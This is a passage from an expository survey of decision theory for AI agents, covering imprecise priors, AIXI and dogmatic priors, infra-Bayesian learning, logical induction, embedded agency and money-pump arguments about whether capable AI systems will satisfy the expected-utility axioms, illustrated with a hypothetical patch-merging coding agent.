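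A designer may also want a guarantee. Testing has an expected utility of at least 0.765 if the true rate is within the range and the test's error rates are correct. This guarantee covers only the average across patches. At a rate of 50 per cent, the agent still breaks the service one time in ten.

The rule becomes too cautious when the range includes unlikely extremes. Suppose the designer lowers the bottom of the coding agent's range from 0.5 to 0.3. Merging only on a pass now has a worst-case value of 0.683, so the agent prefers to hold. It holds even after a pass, because its lowest probability for "sound" is then about 0.66. If 60 per cent of the contributor's patches are actually sound, the agent gives up 0.106 in expected utility on each patch, the full value of the test. It would do the same if the designer thought there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate was as low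 as 0.3, because maxmin ignores how plausible each prior is.

Using every probability from 0 to 1 to represent complete ignorance is worse still. A prior of 0 stays at 0 under Bayes's rule, so the agent would hold the patch no matter how many tests it passed. With a range from 0.001 to 0.999, the agent could merge only after the patch passed six independent tests in a row, each with the original error rates. Only about half of sound patches would pass all six.

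## Agents with unknown environments and limited computation

The coding agent with a range of priors was unsure about one number, the share of sound patches, but it knew that every patch is sound or faulty, how often the test is wrong, and what merging does. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may know none of this. Even an agent that knows the rules of its environment may lack the computing power to work out what follows from them.

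### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an expected-utility agent that assumes little about its environment except that a program could generate it. At each step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, made up of an observation and a reward $r_t$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ of receiving the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, let $\mathcal M$ contain every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of them all:

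$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. A common choice is $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

If the agent cares about its total reward up to step $m$, its action rule is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m}r_k\Big]\,\xi(e_{1:m}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

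where $e_{<t}$ stands for the percepts so far. This is the backwards planning used for a POMDP, except that the agent doesn't know which program is running the world. AIXI considers every sequence of percepts it might receive, assumes that it will choose the best action at each later step, and averages the total reward using $\xi$.

If the true environment is in $\mathcal M$, AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the true value. But Leike and Hutter (2015) stress in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this holds only for the policy AIXI follows. AIXI may never learn what other actions would have achieved, and Laurent Orseau showed that in some computable environments it never comes to act optimally.

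AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Their proof resembles the earlier one that any policy maximises some utility function over histories. Wherever a rival policy departs from a given policy, some environment gives full reward forever to an agent that follows the given policy and no reward to one that departs from it.

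No program can carry out AIXI's rule, or even produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's action, partly because there is no general way to tell whether two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this difficulty. Leike and Hutter prove that a version of this agent is *limit computable*, which means a program can keep revising its answer until it is right, though nobody can tell when that has happened.

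### How much depends on the prior

The weights $w_\nu$ depend on the programming language used to measure program length. For pure prediction this matters little, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. No such bound holds for AIXI, because its beliefs affect which evidence it collects.

Leike and Hutter show this with a *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always hold". Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. The new prior is

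$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same percepts, so no observation changes their relative weight. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the agent expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from departing from $\pi$. If $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the agent expects 0.7 from holding, it will hold every patch forever, because it believes merging one would almost certainly be disastrous.

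Such priors are hard to exclude as unnatural, because on the computer that produces this one, simulating the ordinary computer takes only $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Using a smaller class of hypotheses doesn't help much either, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that don't contain the mixture itself.

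The agent's basic problem is that it explores too little. In environments where no mistake is permanent, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead eventually acts optimally. In other environments, a designer can add a rule that forces the agent to explore, but the agent will then take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. For example, a coding agent that had to try everything would eventually delete the database. The result means that someone modelling an AI system can predict very little from the fact that it has a simplicity prior unless they can also say which prior it has.

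### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Some programs in AIXI's mixture predict a finite stretch of history and then run forever without producing another percept. No algorithm can find and remove them all. These programs' probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is called the *semimeasure loss*.

Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, after which the agent collects no more rewards. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance, meaning that the hypothesis doesn't specify what happens next. The hypothesis then represents a set of distributions, and a Choquet value is the expected utility under the worst of them.

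They give an example with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a chance of 1/2 that the history ends before the payment. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If ending means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\times 2\times 2^{-t}=\tfrac23.$$

If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every later step, since no smaller reward exists in this environment. Action 2 is then worth

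$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\left(2\times 2^{-t}+1-2^{-t}\right)=\tfrac43,$$

so the agent switches to action 2.

The two readings differ because they use different zeros. Suppose we subtract 3 from every reward, so that action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1. On the ignorance reading, both values fall by 3 and the agent still takes action 2. On the death reading, action 1 is now worth −2 and action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent switches to action 2 and risks death. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have an arbitrary zero, but here the modeller has implicitly given death a reward of 0. The readings agree when 0 is the lowest possible reward.

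Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program tends to stop producing output when the agent dies. They concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. A modeller who cares about shutdown should therefore list it as an outcome and give it a utility, instead of leaving it to a technical feature of the prior.

### When no hypothesis is true

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but a real agent can consider only a few. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large. If the true environment has positive prior probability, the prior contains a *grain of truth* and the convergence results apply. Without a grain of truth, Bayes's rule still produces probabilities, but it can assign high probability to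 false predictions.

Suppose the coding agent runs its test ten times on one patch and is certain that the errors are independent, but the test is deterministic, so every run repeats the first result. Each pass multiplies the agent's odds that the patch is sound by 4.5, so after ten passes it puts the chance of a fault at about one in five million. The correct probability is still 0.129, the same as after one pass. An agent cautious enough to give "nothing ships" a utility of 0.999 would still merge the patch and break the service about one time in eight.

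More data doesn't help, because every hypothesis the agent considers treats the errors as independent. If it had given "repeats always agree" a prior probability of one in a million, testing about ten patches this way would typically make that hypothesis more probable than independent errors.

An agent's beliefs may also never converge. Suppose the agent assumes that a contributor's patches are sound at some fixed rate, with all rates equally likely at first. The contributor instead sends patches in runs that double in length: one sound, two faulty, four sound, eight faulty, and so on. At the end of each sound run, the agent's probability that the next patch is sound is exactly 2/3, but the next run is all faulty. By the end of that run, the probability has fallen to nearly 1/3, just as the patches become sound again.

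### Infra-Bayesianism

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators have developed since 2020, a hypothesis assigns each action a closed, convex set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. For example, the hypothesis that at least half of a contributor's patches are sound can be true even if nobody can describe the rest of the environment. The agent values each option by its lowest expected utility across the set, as a maxmin agent does.

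The earlier maxmin agent abandoned its plan to bet on black in Ellsberg's urn once it learned that the ball wasn't yellow. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping a record of what the excluded branches were worth. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each possibility by a scaled distribution $\lambda\mu$ and an offset $b$, which together value a payoff $f$ at $\lambda E_\mu[f]+b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, the update is

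$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)f)\big),$$

followed by a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking. In words, the agent keeps only the part of the distribution inside $L$ and adds the expected payoff outside $L$ to the offset.

If the urn holds $n$ black balls and yellow pays the prize, "not yellow" adds $(60-n)/90$ to the offset. A bet on black is then worth $n/90+(60-n)/90=2/3$ for every $n$. A bet on red is worth $30/90+(60-n)/90$, which falls to 1/3 when $n=60$, so the agent bets on black as planned. If yellow had paid nothing, the offset would be 0 and the agent would bet on red. Its choice therefore depends on a payoff it can no longer receive. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this violation of consequentialism.

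Aryal and colleagues built the first working learner of this kind and tested it on a choice between two options that give a reward with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better option also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1 per cent to be risky had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The experiment supports infra-Bayesianism when a designer has little idea how common traps are and can accept losing a lot of ordinary reward.

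#### Guarantees

The theoretical guarantees come from a setting that Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks an arm $x$ and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows for that arm. The agent then sees an outcome $y$ and gets the reward $r(x,y)$. Its *regret* is its shortfall from what someone who knew $h^*$ could have guaranteed:

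$$R_T=T\,\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}E_P[r(x,y)]-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

Under an $h^*$ in which between 50 and 80 per cent of patches are sound, the most the agent can guarantee is 0.7 per patch, by holding. Low regret against $h^*$ therefore requires an average of only about 0.7, even if 80 per cent of patches really are sound. But Appel and Kosoy note that several hypotheses can be true at once. If the agent also considers "at least 80 per cent are sound", low regret against that hypothesis requires an average of nearly 0.8. So the agent can do well in a friendly environment, provided one of its hypotheses describes what makes the environment friendly.

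Appel and Kosoy determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. For two important classes they get regret of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round falls about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows at the same rate for a special case, in which arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints linking the arm to the average outcome.

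Their learner keeps a region of average outcomes it has reason to think possible, and plays the arm with the best worst case inside that region. If the average of the outcomes it sees falls well outside the region, it enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about $\log T$ enlargements. The learner never needs to discover bad outcomes that the adversary could choose but doesn't. A first version checked the region only after blocks of fixed length and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to order $\sqrt T$ by letting the learner end a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

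The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of the set of probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball. In one example, choosing well is easy for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard. These hardness results don't apply to an agent with a short list of arms, such as merging and holding, because an older efficient algorithm covers that case.

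### Not knowing what follows from what one knows

Suppose the coding agent has the patch's full source code and an exact specification of what it should do. Logic then determines whether the patch meets the specification. An ideal Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so it would already know the answer, and a deterministic test would have no value to it. An actual agent may reasonably assign a probability of 0.6 to the patch meeting the specification and run the test. Its uncertainty is *logical*, and the standard axioms rule out such uncertainty because they assume *logical omniscience*, the ability to see every logical consequence of one's beliefs.

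Blume, Easley and Halpern's derived states can represent an agent that fails to recognize that two sentences are equivalent. These states describe the agent at one moment, but don't specify how its probabilities should change as it thinks.

*Logical induction* replaces omniscience with a standard that a computable agent can meet. Levine describes it as a market in mathematical sentences. On day $n$ the agent sets a price $\mathbb P_n(\varphi)$ for a share that pays 1 if the sentence $\varphi$ turns out to be true, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. The agent meets the standard if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

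Suppose a program gives the right answer on 90 per cent of the inputs $n=1,2,3$ and so on, and no fast method can pick out the exceptions. If the agent kept pricing each sentence "this program gives the right answer on input $n$" at 0.5, a trader could keep buying shares as earlier ones paid out, gaining 0.4 per share on average. To prevent this, the agent must move its prices towards 0.9, even for inputs on which nobody has yet run the program. Similarly, a programmer who has seen many tests pass becomes more confident about untested inputs.

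The criterion concerns only the long run. It allows absurd prices for the first million days, because a trader can make only a finite profit from them, but the coding agent has to decide about its patch today. The known algorithm that satisfies the criterion is also far too slow to use. And because the criterion covers only beliefs, a designer still has to add a rule for choosing actions. The criterion does show that sensible probabilities for unproved statements are possible in principle, which answers the objection that a 60 per cent chance makes no sense when logic already determines the answer.

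### Intractability and approximation

Real agents face far smaller problems than AIXI does, but many of these are intractable too. Leike and Hutter cite a result that deciding whether any policy for a POMDP exceeds a given expected value is PSPACE-complete, even when actions never change the hidden state. (PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and its hardest members are thought to need exponential time.) Choosing among many tests for one patch is a problem of this kind. Some people conclude that expected-utility maximisation can't truly describe any agent that deals with a complicated world.

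The usual reply is that the agent approximates the ideal. Hardness results concern the worst case, and the problems an agent meets may be easier. The as-if reading also doesn't require the agent to do the calculation. Both points are fair, but an approximation can cause systematic errors. Suppose a patch may have two faults, each with a probability of 0.2, which always occur together. The patch is sound with a probability of 0.8, so the agent should merge it. An agent that saves memory by storing only a separate probability for each fault will treat the faults as independent, multiply 0.8 by 0.8, get 0.64 and hold. Both stored probabilities are correct, yet the agent will make this mistake every time. An observer who assumed exact reasoning would conclude that "nothing ships" has a utility of at least 0.8 for the agent. Saying that the agent approximates the ideal therefore helps with prediction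 only if the modeller knows what kind of approximation it uses.

#### Resource-rational choice

One way to supply that knowledge is to assume that the agent makes good use of limited computing power. In a *resource-rational* model, the agent uses the decision procedure $m$ that maximises

$$E[u(\text{outcome of } m)]-\text{cost}(m),$$

where the cost covers time, memory and energy.

In the patch decision with two tests that each reduce utility by 0.04, the best policy was to merge only if both pass. Its expected utility is about 0.770, compared with 0.766 for running one test and merging if it passes. If working out the best policy reduces utility by more than about 0.004, the agent should use the one-test rule instead. Someone who ignored the utility lost to computation would count this as a mistake.

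One objection is that finding the best procedure is itself a hard optimisation problem, which seems to require another procedure, and so on. The regress stops if something else, such as a programmer or a training process, selects the procedure in advance and the agent just runs it. But then the modeller needs evidence that training produced a good procedure. A more practical worry is that almost any behaviour is optimal under some penalty for computation. The model makes predictions only if the modeller measures the penalties separately, for example by counting the text a language model writes before it answers.

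#### Active inference

*Active inference*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed as a theory of the brain, uses one kind of quantity for both belief and action. The agent's beliefs $q$ about the hidden state minimise the *variational free energy*

$$F=\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)},$$

which is the quantity that variational methods minimise, with $p(o,s)$ standing for the probability that the agent's model gives to the observation $o$ and the state $s$ together.

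To choose a policy $\pi$, the agent minimises the *expected free energy*

$$G(\pi)=-E\big[\log\tilde p(o)\big]-E\Big[\sum_s q(s\mid o,\pi)\log\frac{q(s\mid o,\pi)}{q(s\mid\pi)}\Big].$$

Here $\tilde p$ is a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent wants, so $\log\tilde p$ serves as a utility function. The second term is the information the agent expects to gain about the state and works like the information bonus that some POMDP planners add.

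The extra term can change the patch decision. Let $\log\tilde p(o)=\beta u(o)$ plus a constant, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent's preferences count. With a prior of 0.6 and no test, holding scores $0.7\beta$, and the agent learns nothing. Merging scores $0.6\beta$ plus 0.673, because the result will reveal whether the patch was sound. If $\beta$ is below about 6.7, the agent merges, accepting a 40 per cent chance of breaking the service partly to find out what happens. An observer could check whether a system gives up expected utility for information that it can't use. Without such evidence, expected utility is the simpler model, and a designer who wants a coding agent to be careful has a reason to leave out the extra term.

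### Agents that are part of their environment

All the models so far separate the agent from the environment, with only actions and percepts passing between them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but isn't inside the game. But a coding agent runs on the same kind of machine as the service it repairs, and a patch it merges could alter its own program. AIXI can consider environments that punish it for merging the patch, but none in which merging changes how it will choose later, because its action rule assumes that it will keep picking the best action to the end.

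AIXI also can't fully model a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class. Less extreme agents have a similar problem, which Kosoy and Pathak explain with two players, Alice and Bob. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class and learns to do well against every strategy in that class. A strategy that does this may fall outside the class, and then at least one player's assumption about the other is false.

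One possible repair is to let the agent predict its own actions in the same way as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version of AIXI that does this. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent's probability for the correct percept never converges to 1, even when the environment simply repeats each action back to it. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent itself would ever produce such a sequence. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem for deterministic environments.

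A more successful repair uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. Agents with such an oracle can include themselves and one another among their hypotheses. A program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit, so this version of AIXI is easier to compute than the original, though it still needs unlimited computing power.

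Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on this to define agents that form beliefs about a whole universe with themselves in it. These agents learn about others from their own actions. Suppose two copies of the coding agent work on one service, and each must decide whether to run an extra test. Running it reduces the copy's own utility by 0.15 and adds 0.1 to the utility of both. Whatever the other copy does, each gains 0.05 by not running the test, but if both run it, both are 0.05 better off than if neither does. If a copy assigns probability $m$ to the other making the same choice, and conditions on its own choice as in Jeffrey's theory, then running the test is worth $0.1m-0.05$ and not running it is worth $0.1(1-m)$. It should run the test if $m$ is above 0.75. Under *causal decision theory*, it should not run the test whatever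 $m$ is, because neither copy's choice affects the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with Jeffrey. Whichever theory is right, a modeller who treats the other copy as a fixed part of the environment will mispredict agents that reason as Meulemans and colleagues recommend.

The environment may also respond to the agent's policy before the agent acts. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$ whichever policy the agent has, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$, so one box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. Aryal and colleagues found that their infra-Bayesian agent switches to one box at that point. They had told it exactly how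 the predictor works, so the result concerns its decision rule, not its ability to learn. A contributor who can run a copy of the coding agent before submitting a patch can likewise predict what the agent will do.

An agent that can predict its own actions faces a further difficulty. Suppose the coding agent works out from its own program that it will certainly hold. The probability of merging is then 0, so the probability that the service breaks *given* that the agent merges is undefined, and the agent can't compare its options. A designer can make the agent merge at random once in a thousand decisions, so that this probability is defined. But the agent would then estimate what happens when it merges by accident. If accidental merges are most likely when something else has gone wrong, the estimate will make merging look worse than it is.

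## Whether capable AI systems should be expected to satisfy the axioms

Modellers could ignore cyclic, risk-weighted and incomplete preferences if they had good reason to think that capable AI systems won't have them. The best-known argument that they won't relies on money pumps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed it from 2015. Bales notes, however, that Yudkowsky's view is more nuanced than the version set out here.

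That version has two premises, which Bales calls *exploitability* and *avoidance*. According to exploitability, an agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms will accept some series of trades that ends in a sure loss. According to avoidance, highly capable systems won't accept such trades, because developers will have worked hard to make them competent and giving money away for nothing is incompetent. If both premises are true, these systems satisfy all four axioms and choose as if they maximised expected utility. The argument seems to need no information about how anyone will build the systems or what they will want, which is much of its appeal. (Even if it succeeds, it predicts little until the modeller restricts the utility function.)

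### A pump for cyclic preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example set in 1955. A new professor can have contract A (full professor, $5,000), contract B (associate professor, $5,500) or contract C (assistant professor, $6,000). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500, but prefers C to A, because the two steps together aren't worth $1,000. The professor holds contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap. The professor pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

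A professor who knew about all three offers in advance would stop after the first. Accepting the second would lead to accepting the third, which would leave the professor with A and $60 poorer. That is worse than having C and being $20 poorer.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The professor again holds A, and the dean first asks for $20 to go away. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if the professor refuses that too, to swap A for C. The professor reasons backwards. At the last offer they would take C, so the offer before it is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B. If the professor prefers losing $20 and keeping A to having B, they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

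The professor might try to avoid this by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. But when the dean finally offered C, the professor would have to keep A while preferring C to it. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's own preference. A professor who instead stopped preferring C would be conceding that the old preferences were the problem.

### Independence and continuity

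A similar pump works against the risk-weighted coding agent, which violates independence. In the freeze example, the agent valued the plan to hold at 0.49 and the plan it would follow, merging if there was no freeze, at about 0.485. An exploiter can charge it a fee worth 0.003 to remove the option of merging. The agent pays because holding is still worth 0.487 after the fee, and it then holds, which it could have done for free. Gustafsson uses a pump of this form to argue for a weak version of independence. Arguing for the version used in the theorem requires further assumptions, including completeness, and so does Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity.

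Nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Bales describes the closest thing to one, which we can apply to a coding agent that refuses any chance of breaking the service. This agent will pay a penny to replace a patch that has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the service with one that is sure to work. It will pay the same penny if the chance is 1 per cent, or one in a billion, even though the benefit shrinks towards nothing. But the agent gets a safer patch for its penny, so it has no sure loss.

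Gustafsson finds this almost as bad as being exploited, but allows that the principle it violates may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses. Bales doubts that capable systems would avoid it. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it. An adversary could try to get £100 from this system by promising something of infinite value in return. But the system would have to consider whether the adversary was lying, and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would do more good.

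The claim that agents that violate the axioms can be exploited is unsupported for at least one axiom, continuity. Modellers can either use a theory without continuity or keep it as a simplification. Keeping it seems reasonable for a coding agent, unless its developers have given it an absolute rule.

### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

AI systems might be expected to avoid exploitation because several processes select for competence. Developers work to improve their systems, users abandon weaker ones, and AI increasingly helps to train its successors. Bales accepts that this makes systems less exploitable, but doubts that it eliminates exploitability.

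One reason for doubt is that some successful institutions have cyclic preferences. Suppose that on a three-person company board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards vote this way despite fierce competition between companies. Bales also cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many non-human animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans violate them in various ways. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

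Satisfying the axioms may also bring little benefit. A flaw in an agent's preferences does no harm unless someone finds it, wants to exploit it, and has the goods to trade. Coherent preferences also don't protect an agent from fraud, threats, or traders who know more than it does. A contributor who wants to harm the coding agent's owners would probably find it easier to disguise a faulty patch than to exploit a cycle in the agent's preferences.

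Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. It takes computation, and work spent on removing inconsistencies could have gone into making the agent better at spotting faulty patches. Bales adds a less obvious drawback for a system that trains its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives its successor a consistent ranking in which A is better than C. The successor will then give up resources to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

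The comparison with company boards may understate the pressure on AI systems to satisfy the axioms. Someone who wants to exploit a board gets few chances to try, while an adversary with a copy of the coding agent can test millions of offers on it in private. Bales raises the similar possibility that access to an AI's source code would make some kinds of exploitation more likely.

An inconsistent agent can also lose without an adversary. A coding agent that preferred merging to holding, holding to testing and testing to merging might keep undoing its own decisions. Training that rewarded finished work would tend to remove this habit, but only for the choices the agent faced in training. Bales accordingly defends only the weak conclusion that exploitability pushes AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, most strongly in situations they meet often and those where exploitation is a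 serious risk. Only measurement can show how close a particular system has come to maximising expected utility.

### Options that the agent can't rank

Completeness has attracted the most argument, partly because some researchers want AI systems to violate it. Suppose the coding agent serves two teams. One team would merge any patch with more than a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and the other requires 80 per cent. The agent prefers one option to another only if neither team would object and at least one would be better off. It therefore prefers merging when the chance is above 80 per cent, prefers holding when the chance is below 60 per cent, and has a *preferential gap* when the chance is in between.

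A gap differs from indifference in how the agent responds to small improvements. If an agent were indifferent between holding and merging a patch with a 70 per cent chance of being sound, raising that chance to 72 per cent would make it merge, whereas an agent with a gap would still have no preference. This complicates Savage's suggestion of using a tiny bonus to detect indifference, since the bonus may not settle the choice.

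Such preferences can still have a mathematical representation. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, without completeness, some utility function still gives every preferred lottery a higher expected utility, though a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a result that works in both directions, using a set $\mathcal U$ of utility functions. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set for which

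$$L\succsim M\quad\text{if and only if}\quad E_L[u]\geq E_M[u]\ \text{ for every } u\in\mathcal U.$$

This reverses Bewley's theory, which has a set of probability distributions and one utility function. The coding agent needs two utility functions. Both assign 1 to "fix works" and 0 to "service breaks", but the first assigns 0.6 to "nothing ships" and the second assigns 0.8. With a prior of 0.6 and the original test, merging only on a pass has an expected utility of 0.768 under the first function and 0.844 under the second. Under each function, this is better than merging or holding without the test, so the agent runs the test even though its teams disagree about how bad it is to ship nothing.

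When no option beats all the others, the modeller needs a rule for what the agent may choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses two. One permits any option that no other option beats on every utility function. The other permits only options that are best on at least one utility function. Suppose an agent with two utility functions can merge a patch that has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, hold it, or toss a coin to decide, which causes a delay that reduces utility by 0.01. Merging scores 0.7 on both functions, holding scores 0.6 and 0.8, and the coin toss scores 0.64 and 0.74. The first rule permits the coin toss because neither alternative beats it on both functions, while the second excludes it because it is not the best on either.

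### Pumps for incomplete preferences

The two-team agent could make the same pair of trades as an agent that follows Bewley's rule without inertia. Let A be merging a patch with a 72 per cent chance of being sound, A-minus be merging one with a 70 per cent chance, and B be holding. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either, so it might trade A for B and then B for A-minus.

Nothing forces it to do so, however. It could keep A or stop at B without going against any preference. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump *non-forcing*, and constructs another that forces the agent to lose. It uses a cautious principle: don't refuse a sure thing if refusing might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. The agent again starts with a 72 per cent patch, which it keeps if it refuses all four of these offers:

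| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses, it might end up |
|---|---|---|
| First | merging at 71 per cent | merging at 70 per cent, or holding |
| Second | merging at 70 per cent | holding |
| Third | holding | holding after a delay, or merging at 72 per cent |
| Fourth | holding after a delay | merging at 72 per cent |

The agent can't rank the two results of the fourth offer, so it might choose either. At the third offer, refusing might lead to a delay and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to holding, so it would hold. The second offer is then a choice between merging at 70 per cent and holding, which the agent can't rank either. At the first offer, refusing might lead to 70 per cent and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to 71. So it accepts 71 per cent, even though it could have kept 72.

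Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour, but does not argue the point in detail.

### Never settling for less than it declined

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simple policy that he thinks would let an agent avoid all these losses. An agent that has turned down an option should never later choose one it likes less. After trading A for B, the coding agent would refuse A-minus. In the four-offer pump, it would never accept a delay after refusing to hold immediately, or 70 per cent after refusing 71. Refusing the first offer could then lead only to holding or to merging at 72 per cent. Neither is worse than merging at 71 per cent, so the cautious principle no longer requires the agent to accept the first offer.

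This policy never makes a far-sighted agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it did. The agent has declined A and now faces a choice between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so both options are worse than the one it declined. An agent that had foreseen this choice would have kept A. The professor with cyclic preferences could not avoid the problem this way, because keeping A meant turning down a contract they preferred.

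Sami Petersen developed this idea into a general rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each point, the agent considers every plan still open to it. It discards any plan that it likes less than another, along with any that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. If some of the remaining plans would have survived this test earlier, when more plans were open, it also drops those that would not have. It then chooses freely among the rest.

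Petersen proved that an agent using this rule never pursues a plan when, given what it knew, it had another available that it preferred. The agent's preferences don't have to be complete, or even fully transitive. They only have to avoid chains of options in which each is at least as good as the next but the agent strictly prefers the last to the first. The result also holds under uncertainty. If the agent reasons backwards, it holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

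Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind because they violate *decision-tree separability*, the principle that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational. Once the agent has given up A, it can't get A back, so the loss of A is a sunk cost. The agent has no preference between B and A-minus, so taking A-minus at that point doesn't seem irrational, even if it makes the earlier trade look foolish.

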